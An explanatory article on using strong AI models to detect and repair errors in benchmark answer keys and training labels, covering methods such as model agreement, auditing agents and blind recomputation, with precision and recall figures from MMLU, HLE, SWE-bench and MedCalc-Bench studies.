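# Using a stronger AI to clean the ground truth used to judge weaker AIs

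## Ground truth, its errors, and why models now correct it

Developers test an AI model by asking it questions and counting how often its answers match stored ones. The stored answers are the ground truth, a term for the answers, labels or tests that a scoring or training program treats as correct, whether or not they are. People wrote most of the stored answers, sometimes by copying them from textbooks and online quizzes, and some are wrong. Developers and researchers now use strong AI models to find the faulty ones and remove or replace them. This saves experts a great deal of work, but it also means that one model's judgement helps set the standard for judging other models, and sometimes for judging that same model.

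A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. An item is a question together with everything the benchmark stores about it, and the answer key is the ground truth for all the items. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), one of the most widely used benchmarks, has about 14,000 multiple-choice items in 57 subjects, and its key is a list of letters. Harder benchmarks store more for each item. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 difficult questions from many fields. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026) splits each HLE item into a problem, a final answer and, where one exists, a reference solution, which is the reasoning that leads to the answer. Scoring uses only the final answer, so a mistake in the reference solution doesn't affect any model's score, but a contradiction between the solution and the answer suggests an error in the item.

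In programming benchmarks, the ground truth is a set of tests. SWE-bench takes its items from real problem reports in 12 public Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, each item comes with the human-written fix and with unit tests, short programs that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. The evaluated model gets only the old code and the report, according to the research group Epoch AI. It writes a patch, and the scoring program runs the unit tests along with others that already passed and should still pass. These are called hidden tests because the model does not see them. A hidden test that depends on a detail missing from the report will fail a patch that works.

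Ground truth is used to score and train models. Scores help developers decide whether to release a model, and OpenAI uses them in safety assessments under its Preparedness Framework, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a question, and a program compares each one with a stored answer, called a reward label. Training then makes attempts like the matching ones more likely. A wrong reward label therefore changes the model itself, while a wrong benchmark answer only makes the measurement of its ability less accurate.

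### One wrong answer

One MMLU question is about how US net exports (exports minus imports) and GDP (the total value of what the country produces) change when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system into the United States. According to the answer key, both fall. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that twelve models that two researchers ran on MMLU in 2026 all chose a different answer, that net exports fall and GDP stays the same.

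The models are right. Textbooks write GDP as C + I + G + (X − M), that is, consumption, investment, government purchases, and exports minus imports. Imports are subtracted only because C, I and G already include spending on foreign goods. The St. Louis Fed's *How Do Imports Affect GDP?* (2018) gives the example of a $30,000 imported car. The purchase adds $30,000 to both C and M, so GDP does not change. Whoever wrote the MMLU answer seems to have subtracted the import without first adding the purchase.

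A model loses a point under this key for getting the economics right and gains one for repeating a common misconception. Using the same item as a reward label would push a model towards the misconception during training.

### How common such errors are

Errors in ground truth are older than today's language models. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten standard collections of images, text and audio. For each example, they had a classifier that hadn't trained on it predict the label. They used the predictions to estimate how often each class was mislabeled as each other class, and flagged the examples where the classifier gave another label much more probability than the stored one. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example, or a random sample of them in the two largest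 collections. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags. In ImageNet, the best-known image benchmark, the algorithm flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 validation photographs and the workers confirmed 2,916, about 6% of the set. The average error rate across the ten collections was at least 3.3%. It could be higher because nobody checked the examples without a flag. Northcutt and colleagues also found mistaken corrections that all five workers had supported. Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of the models, but they found the ranking fragile because larger networks reproduced the mistaken labels more often than small ones did. With only 6% more mislabelled examples in ImageNet, the small ResNet-18 would have beaten the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels.

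*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang et al., 2024) describes MMLU-Redux, a manual revision of part of MMLU. Fourteen experts reviewed 5,700 items, 100 from each subject, and consulted the original source wherever they could find it. They checked whether the question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether the answer key gave that option. More than 9% of the sampled items were faulty. The estimate for all of MMLU is lower, 6.49%, because the sample drew equally from subjects of different sizes.

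Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57% of the items the team analysed. The answer key was wrong for about a third of the virology sample, often on easy questions, so the team suspected a mistake in extracting the questions from a textbook. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, scored 57% on the whole virology sample and 93% on the items without faults. The experts did not always agree on which items were faulty. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, three annotators reached 1.0 in formal logic but only 0.67 in virology.

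Some wrong marks come from the grader, the program that compares an output with the answer key, rather than from the key itself. Truong, in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, gives the example of a grader that rejects "4.00" because the key has "4". In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited 152 cases from three physics benchmarks and attributed 148 to the benchmark or its grader and only four to real model errors. Grader errors were the main cause in the two benchmarks with rule-based graders, while in the third, UGPhysics, 18 of the 22 cases were faults in the benchmark itself. Cleaning the key doesn't fix a bad grader, so an audit has to distinguish errors in the key from errors in the grader.

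### Why experts cannot check everything

MMLU-Redux did not review 8,342 items, and it did not replace the answers in the key with those its experts suggested. For SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned version of SWE-bench, three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems. This took more than 5,000 reviews to produce a final set of 500, and OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that flaws remained. The revision of HLE used outside reviewers, two expert teams that independently proposed repairs, and another group of experts that chose between the proposals. Models supplied trial answers during the process. In the result, 668 items were unchanged, 1,143 had been repaired, and 689 were still uncertain, either because the experts disagreed or because they lacked the relevant knowledge.

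More labour would not solve all of this. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, argue that the specialists who write modern test items struggle to see the gaps in them because they take the missing context for granted, and that non-specialists cannot fill those gaps. They instead propose an auditing agent built on Claude Opus 4.7. It checked 34,285 items from 168 benchmarks, six times as many items as Gema's experts read, and flagged major problems in 25.7% of the items. The true share of faulty items could be much lower or higher.

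### The pipeline in five steps

Most cleaning efforts follow some version of this sequence:

1. Flag. The cleaning model reads the items and marks those that may be faulty.
2. Propose a new answer. The same model, another model or an expert writes what the key should contain.
3. Adjudicate. Somebody, usually a human expert, decides whether the flagged item is faulty and what its answer should be.
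4. Freeze the new key. The maintainers fix it as a numbered or named version, so that everyone uses the same one.
5. Score or train on it.

Real projects skip or merge steps. When OpenAI examined SWE-bench Pro, a later coding benchmark, it stopped after adjudication. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 suspect tasks. AI agents then investigated each one, a human made the final call, and experienced engineers reviewed the tasks separately. OpenAI found roughly 30% of the benchmark broken and withdrew its endorsement. Epoch AI went on to produce a new key for its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath after an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical question answering, used Claude Opus 5.5 as the adjudicator instead of a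 human expert. The model judged the keys of 612 questions and flagged 136. A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, gave up defending it in 125 cases. The study removed those 125 questions and scored twelve models again.

Precision and recall measure how well the flagging works. Precision is the share of flagged items that are faulty, and recall is the share of faulty items that are flagged. Suppose that 6.49% of MMLU's 14,042 items are faulty, or about 911, and that a cleaning model flags 80% of these but also 5% of the sound items. It would correctly flag 729 items and wrongly flag 657. Its precision would be only 53% because sound items outnumber faulty ones by 14 to 1. An adjudicator would have to read about 1,390 items, a tenth of the benchmark, and 182 faulty ones would stay in the key unreviewed.

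Measuring precision or recall requires knowing which items are faulty. Wang and colleagues had a partial list for Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, because its maintainers had prepared their own repairs, covering 21 distinct faults. The agent (running here on the slightly older Opus 4.6) reported 24 faults, and 14 of them closely matched the list. Counted over faults rather than whole items, recall was 14/21, or 67%, and precision was 14/24, or 58%. The true precision is at least 58%, since a report with no match may still describe a real fault that the maintainers missed. The true recall may be lower than 67%, since the 21 don't include faults that nobody has found yet.

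Models have only recently become able to flag errors this well. Gema and colleagues also tested four leading models of 2024 on finding the errors in MMLU-Redux. The best set-up, Claude 3 Opus with access to Wikipedia passages, found 83% of the errors, but only by raising so many false alarms that its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 29 out of 100.

### Removing, re-answering, rewriting

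Once adjudication confirms a fault, the maintainers can remove the item, change its answer or rewrite its question, depending on where the fault lies. The question about the imported entertainment system needs only a new answer, because the correct option is already there. Gema and colleagues found an econometrics question that refers to "equation 16" of a text the item does not include. A new answer would not fix that item, so the maintainers must supply the equation or drop the item. Professional law questions that leave out the jurisdiction need it added.

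Wrong answers may be the smaller part of the problem. Of the 125 questions removed in *From Small to Large*, the audit classed 22 as having wrong keys, 3 as having outdated keys, 37 as having another equally defensible option, and 63 as ambiguous or flawed. Changing the keyed answer would properly fix only about a fifth of the 125.

Removing an item is the cautious choice because it adds no new claim that could be false, but it shrinks the test and can change its mix of subjects and difficulty. Changing the answer keeps the question, but the score then depends on the new answer being right. Rewriting is the largest change because it in effect creates a new item, so earlier scores on the old one can't be compared with scores on the new one. Zhai and colleagues therefore allowed rewriting only where the item would still test what its author meant to test.

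### What "stronger" means

A model used to clean ground truth may be stronger than whoever wrote the answer key, or stronger than the models being evaluated. Being stronger than the key's writers is a low standard on MMLU, because students gathered the questions from free online sources and many of the errors look like copying mistakes. It is a much stronger claim on HLE, where specialists wrote the questions. The second comparison applies when, for example, a developer has its largest model prepare the key for small ones. A model can be stronger in one sense but not the other. Last year's best model may well improve a key that students made, and that key may then be used to grade this year's better models. Even a model that is stronger in both senses is stronger only on average. If it answers 95% of a subject's questions correctly, it is wrong on one in twenty, and its overall score does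 not show which.

The cleaning model is often one of the models that the cleaned benchmark will score. Wang and colleagues took part of their collection from the benchmarks that accompanied five recent model releases, including Opus 4.7, their auditor. This is called circularity, where a standard depends on the judgement of the models it is supposed to test, or of other models from the same developer or lineage.

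Adding more models does not remove the circularity by itself. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), which presents an index of how far AI can do the tasks of different occupations, used a group of models to produce its labels. The team asked three outside models and four people to choose between those labels and older ones, but decided not to treat the result as evidence. This was partly because the outside models were also from 2026 and worked from the same instructions, so their agreement might show only how 2026 models tend to judge. The imported entertainment system is an easier case because the rules of national accounting settle it, whichever model flagged it. Zhai and colleagues had no such independent standard for the 689 HLE items that are still uncertain.

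## How a strong model finds suspect answers

Methods of flagging suspect answers differ mainly in what the cleaning model sees. For example, an auditor sees the question and its stored answer, while a blind solver sees only the question. Each method tends to miss different kinds of errors.

| Method | Input | What raises a flag | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement against the key | Several models' answers to the item | The models give the same answer and the key gives another | Errors where even one model sides with the key |
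| Auditor with the key | The question and everything stored about it | The model judges the answer wrong or the question faulty | Wrong answers that the model finds convincing |
| Blind re-solve | The question alone | The model's own answer differs from the key | Wrong answers that the model also gives |
| Agent | All the files of a task, sometimes with records of past attempts | The instructions, the environment and the tests conflict | Faults that appear only when the task runs, unless the records show them |
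| Response statistics | A list of which models passed which items | Strong models fail an item that weak models pass | Errors on items that every model passes or every model fails |

### Agreement among models

The simplest method reuses ordinary test runs. A maintainer collects several models' answers to a benchmark and flags the items where the models agree with each other but not with the answer key. The reasoning is that models working independently would seldom choose the same wrong answer, so their agreement suggests a mistake in the key.

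Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tried a strict version on MMLU, EconoTimes reported in December 2026. They ran four models each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 items and looked for items where all twelve models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. They found 69, about 1.3% of the items, including the question about the imported entertainment system. The experts behind MMLU-Redux had already found the key wrong in 34 of these. Yue and Vance examined the other 35, found 29 more wrong keys and could not settle six. The key was wrong in all 63 resolved cases, so precision is between 91% (63/69), if all six unsettled keys are right, and 100%, if all six are wrong.

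The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63 cases. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and for the other the experts chose an option that neither the key nor the models had given.

Recall was much worse. The 5,406 items included 85 whose keys MMLU-Redux had already corrected, and all twelve models agreed on a different answer from the old key on only 34 of them, a recall of 40%. On the other 51, at least one model gave the keyed answer or the models split between different options. Adding the 29 newly found errors would raise recall to 63 out of 114, or 55%, but the 40% is the fairer figure. Those 29 were found only because the method flagged them, and any similar errors it missed could not be counted.

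The demand for unanimity explains much of this. Each extra model makes it more likely that at least one will match a wrong key, either because it makes the same mistake or because it memorised the benchmark during training. A looser rule catches more errors but also flags more correct keys. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, checked by hand every multiple-choice question on which at most one model's answer matched the key. The check found two wrong keys in a high-school exam, one of which listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. The other questions with very low scores were hard, depended on an image or referred to another question. The check would have missed any wrong key that two or more models matched.

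The assumption that models err independently is also weak. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models' answers on MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 questions about images. On 134 items (8.9%), all the usable answers agreed with each other but not with the key. For 17 of these, only two models had given a usable answer. When two models were both wrong according to the key, they chose the same option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% when the researchers shuffled the items to break the pairing. Wrong keys explain some of that overlap, because two models that both give the true answer are then counted as making the same mistake. The rest comes from shared mistakes, so three matching answers are weaker evidence than three independent ones. The study offers the 134 items as candidates for human review, not as confirmed errors.

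### Adding the models' confidence

A maintainer can also use a model's reported confidence to flag only high-confidence disagreements with the existing labels. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* on four datasets from TRUE, a benchmark whose labels record whether a text is consistent with a source passage. The texts are summaries, dialogue replies, factual claims and paraphrases.

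The researchers used four models (GPT-4, PaLM 2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B) with four differently worded prompts. Each model had to answer with a single character, 1 for consistent or 0 for inconsistent. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next character, so the researchers averaged the probabilities of 0 and 1 over all the models and prompts. The label with the higher average became the ensemble's prediction, and that average became its confidence. In one example, the source passage describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee in 2016 and the text reads "She is the nominee in 2016." The original label was "inconsistent", but the ensemble predicted "consistent" with a confidence of 0.98, and the experts agreed with the ensemble.

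The test set had 640 examples, 160 from each dataset. Two experts from the research team relabelled the disputed examples without seeing the original label or the ensemble's prediction, then discussed the cases where they differed. Depending on the dataset, the ensemble disputed between 17.5% and 39.4% of the labels, and the experts found between 6.2% and 21.2% of all labels wrong. Dividing the second figure by the first for each dataset gives the ensemble's precision when every disagreement counts as a flag, which ranges from 28% for the paraphrases to 62% for the dialogue replies. Where the ensemble's confidence was above 95%, more than two-thirds of the disputed labels were wrong. A higher threshold therefore gives the experts fewer labels to check, but they miss the errors that the ensemble disputed with less confidence.

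Nahum and colleagues also paid crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label 400 of the examples, with three workers labelling each one. On the scale from 0 (chance agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), the workers scored only 0.07. The four models scored 0.52 with each other, and GPT-4 scored 0.71 with itself across the four prompts. The two experts started at 0.49 and reached 0.85 after discussion, though they labelled only the disputed examples, which were harder. The team estimated that labelling by models costs 100 to 1,000 times less than labelling by people. The crowd workers needed only minimal qualifications, so the comparison doesn't cover trained annotators.

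This design cannot measure recall, because the researchers accepted the original label without an expert check wherever the ensemble agreed with it. The error rates they report are therefore minimums, and the ensemble counts as correct wherever it makes the same mistake as the original annotators.

### An auditor that reads the key

In both of these methods, the models only answer the test questions. A maintainer can instead show a strong model the question with its stored answer and ask whether the answer is correct. This check can identify the kind of fault, such as an outdated answer, a second defensible option or a missing detail, which a vote cannot. The risk is that the model accepts a plausible wrong answer because it has seen it.

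Claude Opus 5.5 worked this way in *From Small to Large*, the medical study that audited 612 answer keys. The questions were grouped by how twelve other models had answered them, but Opus 5.5 did not know a question's group or those models' answers. It flagged 68 of the 445 questions on which the leading models disagreed, 68 of the 107 that all twelve had missed, and none of the 60 on which all twelve had matched the published key. The second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, upheld 60 of the flags in the first group and 65 in the second.

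The second review upheld 125 of 136 flags, or 92%. This figure measures agreement between models rather than precision, since clinicians have yet to review the flagged questions. The second reviewer was told to defend the key, which makes its review a harder test than simply asking for a second opinion. On 94 of the questions that all twelve models missed, at least eight of the models gave the same non-key answer. The flag survived on 59 of these, and on 45 the reviewer's own answer matched the one those models gave. We would expect this pattern if the keys are wrong, but also if current models share a misconception about medicine.

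The zero out of 60 is harder to interpret. These questions may all have correct keys, since a wrong key could enter this group only if all twelve models gave the same wrong answer. That should be rare unless they memorised the key, because the models ranged from very strong ones to Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model that scored 67% on the US licensing questions. But Opus 5.5 is likely to share a mistake that all twelve models make, so the auditor is least reliable on the errors this group could contain. It would probably have reported few or no errors even if the group contained some.

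Two details make the auditor's judgement of these 60 questions more credible. It flagged 64% of the questions that all the models had missed, so it was not reluctant to flag, and it couldn't have inferred from the other models' success that these 60 were fine. It also looked for ambiguity and found none, although an ambiguous question could have been among the 60 without any shared misconception, since every model can guess the intended meaning.

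The sample is also too small to settle much. If 5% of the questions were faulty, even an auditor that never misses an error would find none in a sample of 60 about 4.6% of the time, so the result is compatible with an error rate of about 5%. All twelve models matched the answer key on 1,448 of the study's 3,076 questions, and 5% of those would be about 70 faulty items. Most of these questions are probably sound, given that twelve very different models agree with the key, but the audit adds little to that evidence. Having clinicians answer a few hundred of the questions without seeing the key would provide much better evidence.

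### Solving the item blind

Hiding the answer key from the model removes the risk that the key sways it. The model solves the question, and a program compares its answer with the stored one. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) did this for MMLU questions that two other models had both missed. A GPT model received each question with its four options and had to reply with one capital letter and no explanation. This takes little compute, but it forces the model to choose a letter even when no option is correct or the question lacks essential context. A mismatch also doesn't show whether the key, the question or the solver is at fault.

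*When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) used a committee of models to check the labels on training examples collected from the failures of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that answers yes-or-no questions about images. A failure is useful for training only if the label is right, because a wrong label teaches the model to contradict the image. Each judge saw the image and the question, but not the label or Qwen's answer, and could answer "uncertain". The study dropped an example if most judges contradicted its label, if most were uncertain or if there was no majority.

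The researchers also examined 100 of the failures and found 45 real model errors, 37 wrong labels and 18 ambiguous questions. The committee rejected 36 of the 37 wrong labels, but it kept only two-thirds of the real model errors, so it also threw out about 15 examples whose labels were right. The study describes the committee as "a filter, not ground truth". Losing some good examples is reasonable for training data, because many remain after the committee keeps a third of 45,430 failures. On a benchmark, the same filter would do more harm. A question that the judges cannot solve looks the same as a question with a wrong key, so a maintainer who dropped every question where the judges disagreed with the key would remove many of the hardest items.

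The committee's 97% recall also applies only to questions that Qwen had failed. When Qwen gave the same wrong answer as the label, the example counted as a success, so the committee never reviewed it.

### Agents that inspect the files

Faults in a programming task may lie in a test script or a missing tool, so a model has to inspect more than the question and answer. Auto Benchmark Audit, the system that Wang and colleagues ran on 168 benchmarks, uses two agents. One downloads the benchmark and records where each task keeps its instructions, reference solution, environment and tests. The other inspects those files with command-line tools. For each fault it reports, it has to name the kind (instructions, environment or evaluation), rate the severity, cite the file that proves it, explain the consequence for scoring and suggest a fix. The adjudicator can then open the cited file to check the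 finding. In one typical fault, the instructions require sorted records, but the test accepts only one order, which depends on a second sorting rule missing from the instructions.

The agent can work from the task's files alone, which Wang and colleagues call static mode, or it can also read records of earlier attempts at the task, which they call trajectory mode. The records reveal faults that appear only at runtime, such as a program that the instructions require but the environment lacks. On average, static mode found 53% of the major problems that trajectory mode found on the same benchmarks.

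In static mode, the agent found major problems in 25.7% of tasks. The rate was highest in benchmarks of AI safety (42.2%) and medicine (41.5%) and lowest in mathematics (13.2%) and coding (14.1%). To measure precision, human reviewers checked 56 findings that the agent had rated as major. They fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. For 30 minor findings, the figures were 63% and 83%. For 25 major findings from SWE-bench Verified, where the agent had records of earlier attempts, the figures were 92% and 96%.

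Multiplying 25.7% by 0.73 suggests that about 19% of the tasks have a confirmed major fault, but this is a rough estimate. The 56 findings came from 12 well-known benchmarks, so they are weak evidence of the agent's precision on the many less prominent ones. The flagged tasks also averaged 1.6 major findings each, so a task can still be faulty after a reviewer rejects one finding.

Wang and colleagues also measured the agent's recall on two scientific benchmarks with lists of known faults, again running it on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent found 10 of the 12 known faults in ScienceAgentBench (83%) but only 15 of the 24 in BixBench (63%). The origin of the lists may explain part of the gap. Both come from *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), which describes another automated auditor, BenchGuard. BenchGuard found the 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench, and the benchmark's authors confirmed them, so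 finding them again mainly shows that two model-based auditors detect similar faults. The 24 faults in BixBench came from human experts who had independently revised its tasks, so 63% is the better estimate of recall. The agent's precision on BixBench was 50%, compared with 39% for BenchGuard. As on Terminal-Bench 2, these precision figures are minimums.

### Response statistics, then a first review

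A maintainer can also find suspect items without having a model review them, using a table of passes and fails with a row for each model and a column for each item. If a benchmark measures a single ability, models with high total scores should be more likely to pass any given item. A wrong key can reverse this pattern, because strong models give the correct answer and are marked wrong, while some weak models happen to choose the keyed option.

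Item response theory, which test designers developed for exams taken by people, puts this into a formula. In a common version, the probability that a model of ability θ passes an item is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the difficulty of the item and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A sound item has a positive a. If the data fit best with an a close to zero or below it, ability doesn't help on that item, and somebody should read it.

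Truong and his co-authors used statistics of this kind to choose questions for expert review in nine benchmarks. In the best case, 84% of the questions they selected were flawed. They also had a language model review the selected questions first and identify what seemed wrong, which further reduced the experts' work. This helps because the statistics don't show why a question was flagged. A wrong key, an ambiguous question, a faulty grader, or a sound question that needs an unusual skill can all produce the same odd pattern. If every model passes a question, or every model fails it, there is no pattern to analyse.

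Most studies adjudicate only the flagged items. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) also reports an error rate for the rest. Of the items its method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. Among the 200 most suspicious items, precision was 95%. Even a 3% error rate can leave many faulty items undetected, because far more items are unflagged than flagged. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 items and the method flags 500. At these rates, 405 of the flagged items and 285 of the 9,500 unflagged ones would be faulty, so recall would be 59%.

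In the same study, one reward model (a model that scores other models' outputs during training) agreed with 78% of the labels the method had marked as wrong, while comparable reward models agreed with 38%. It had probably trained on the benchmark or on data tuned to it. A model like that also agrees with wrong labels when models vote, and one is enough to prevent a unanimous vote against a label.

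Other statistical signals have performed worse. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested signals based on the probabilities that models assign to each answer option. Of 373 MMLU items that the MMLU-Redux experts had also reviewed, nine were flawed, and the signals caught two to four of them. Nine errors are too few for a reliable estimate, and the paper recommends using the signals only to decide which items people should read first.

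### Why high precision says little about recall

An adjudicator who reads every flagged item learns how many are faulty, which gives the precision. Recall also depends on how many faulty items the method did not flag, and the adjudicator can't learn that from the flagged items. Without MMLU-Redux, Yue and Vance would have known that at least 91% of their flags were right, but not that the method missed 60% of the errors on the experts' list.

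A stricter threshold for flagging answers can also raise precision while lowering recall. Requiring twelve votes instead of three, or 95% confidence instead of 60%, leaves mostly the obvious errors. Reports on cleaning efforts usually give the precision, because checking the flagged answers is already part of the work. Measuring recall requires a separate list of known errors, which few benchmarks have.

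Two studies outside benchmark scoring used data with known errors. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) tested ways to detect errors in databases of material properties compiled from scientific papers. One method compares published reports on the same material, and another has a model audit each entry. *Adjudicator* (2025) tested models on 1,000 category labels, half of them wrong. It compared a single model, a council of models, and a council that also had a knowledge graph, which is a structured record of how the categories relate.

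| Method | Precision | Recall | Known errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve models, unanimous (Yue and Vance) | 91–100% | 40% | 85 MMLU keys that experts had corrected |
| Agent (Wang and colleagues) | 50% | 63% | 24 faults that experts found in BixBench |
| Agreement between published reports (*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*) | 98% | 58% | Errors in 15% of the test data |
| Model audit (same study) | 84% | 72% | Same |
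| Both, plus checks against physical laws (same study) | 85% | 81% | Same |
| Single model (*Adjudicator*) | 66% | 38% | 500 wrong labels among 1,000 |
| Council of models (same study) | 85% | 45% | Same |
| Council with knowledge graph (same study) | 100% | 98% | Same |

Rows from different studies can't be ranked against each other because their tasks and proportions of wrong labels differ. High precision is easier to achieve when half the labels are wrong. If the council without the knowledge graph misjudged the same proportions of correct and faulty items on a benchmark where 6.49% of items are faulty, as in MMLU, its precision would fall from 85% to about 28%.

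Comparisons within a study are more informative. Agreement between published reports was almost never wrong, but it requires at least three reports on a material, and many materials have only one or two. The model audit could still judge those materials, so the two methods together found more errors than either alone. In *Adjudicator*, replacing one model with a council raised precision by 19 percentage points but recall by only seven. Recall rose sharply once the models had the knowledge graph, and they gained far more from this outside information than from each other's opinions. However, the graph may have come close to containing the answers, because the study classified its errors by their distance in the category hierarchy. A benchmark maintainer will rarely have anything as good.

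Recall on a real answer key is probably lower than most of these figures suggest, because a model is more likely to miss the errors that experts also missed and so left off their list.

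## How a strong model writes the replacement answer

Flagging an answer as suspect doesn't supply a better one. On a multiple-choice test, the right answer is usually among the other options, but when the answer is a number worked out from a page of text, the cleaning model has to produce it from scratch. Older models helped write the answer key for MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark of medical calculations, and a stronger model later rewrote much of it this way.

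Each item has a patient note and a question asking for a score or measurement that doctors normally get from an online calculator, such as the patient's risk of stroke. The benchmark covers 55 calculators. Nineteen are rule-based and add up points for the criteria a patient meets, and for these the evaluated model's answer must match the key exactly. The other 36 use equations, and the grader accepts a number within 5% of the key, but dates must match exactly.

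Khandekar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *MedCalc-Bench*, describe how they made the key for the 1,047 test items. GPT-3.5 searched a collection of more than 180,000 patient notes for ones that suited each calculator, and GPT-4 extracted the values the calculator needed. Medical professionals checked and corrected those values. For 21 calculators no suitable notes remained, so the team generated notes from templates for ten of them and clinicians wrote notes for the other eleven. A script for each calculator then computed the answers:

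answer = g(x₁, x₂, …, xₘ)

Here the x's are the values taken from the note, and g is the rule in the script. A misread value makes one answer wrong, while a mistake in g can make the answer wrong for every patient that part of the rule applies to.

### The audit

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Enhancing the Clinical Validity of a Task Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, audited the original release, v1.0, and then recomputed its answers with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. The auditor could search the web and had access to everything stored about an item, including the extracted values and the step-by-step explanation of the answer. The team instructed it to redo the calculation where possible, but not to be critical for the sake of it, and then to answer yes or no on whether the stored answer was correct. They ran the audit five separate times on each item and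 flagged the label if at least four runs rejected it. They flagged 279 of the 1,047 labels (26.6%), across 40 of the 55 calculators.

Some labels were wrong because GPT-4 had misread the note. One item asks for a patient's albumin-corrected anion gap, which doctors use to look for the cause of acid in the blood:

sodium − (chloride + bicarbonate) + 2.5 × (4 − albumin)

The note gives 136 for sodium, 101 for chloride and 5 for bicarbonate, so the anion gap before correction is 30. It doesn't mention albumin. GPT-4 used the hemoglobin level of 17.1 instead, and the script computed 30 + 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = −2.75. No patient has an albumin level of 17.1 g/dL, but the human check didn't catch the error.

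Errors in the script made other labels wrong. The Glasgow Coma Scale measures consciousness by adding scores for a patient's eye, verbal and motor responses, and the script counted one value twice. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) reports that "liver disease" was misspelled in the script for the Charlson Comorbidity Index, a measure of a patient's other illnesses, so no patient with liver disease received the points for it.

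In the remaining cases the question had no answer. One item asks for a sodium level corrected for high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was 33 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. The correction is for the dilution of sodium that occurs when high blood sugar draws water into the blood, so it doesn't apply to this patient. The stored answer, 139.392, comes from putting 33 into the usual formula anyway: 141 + 0.024 × (33 − 100).

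A physician on the team reviewed seven flagged items in his specialty and agreed with the auditor on all seven. He had picked the items himself and read the auditor's criticism along with the label, so his agreement is only weak support for the other 272 flags.

### Recomputing the answer blind

The audit judged each old answer but did not produce a replacement. The auditor had also seen the old answer and the reasoning behind it, which could have swayed its judgment. Ye and colleagues therefore had Gemini recompute every score from only the note and the question.

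The prompt required Gemini to look up the currently accepted formula with Google Search, preferring sources such as MDCalc, the calculator website from which the benchmark took its 55 tasks. Gemini then had to extract each relevant value, match it to a part of the formula and do the calculation, running code if the arithmetic was difficult. If the note lacked a necessary value and Gemini could not reasonably infer it, it had to answer "unknown".

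This avoids the bugs in the scripts but loses their consistency. A script applies one formula to every patient, while separate runs of a model may use different versions of the formula for different patients. The stored explanation would have shown which version was intended, but a blind solver can't see it.

Because the strong model is told to use current rules, its label can also differ from the old one without either being a mistake. For example, one calculator converts opioid doses into the equivalent dose of morphine. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used to recommend multiplying methadone doses above 60 mg a day by 12, and now recommends multiplying them by 4.7. For a patient on 80 mg a day, the result is 960 mg under the old rule and 376 mg under the new one. Some US states still publish the older conversion, and the question doesn't specify which to use.

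Repairing the scripts is an alternative to recomputing each answer. With help from GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, Krohn-Grimberghe checked all 55 against their clinical sources and fixed more than 20 errors. The later version of the benchmark has 20 questions for each calculator, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks that includes it. One repaired line of code can therefore correct up to 20 answers, all by the same rule. Repairing a script can't correct a misread hemoglobin level, though, and whoever repairs it still has to choose a version of the formula. One of the fixes replaced MELD-Na, a score for the severity of liver disease, with its successor, MELD 3.0, which was an update rather than a bug fix.

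Script errors also remained in MedCalc-Bench Verified, the corrected version released by the benchmark's own creators. Krohn-Grimberghe gave GPT-5.2 the 198 items from it that a weaker model had failed, and GPT-5.2 missed 58. He attributed 19 of those misses to the answer key or the grader, and ten of the 19 came from a mismatched variable name in a single script. He examined only items that both models had failed, so there may be more such errors.

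### Voting among copies

Gemini's answer to a question can vary from run to run. Ye and colleagues collected five answers for each item and accepted an answer only if a supermajority of the runs agreed on it. This produced what they call high-confidence labels for 887 of the 1,047 test items (85%). They deferred the other 160, which received no new label. Of the 887 accepted answers, 66 (7.4%) were "unknown".

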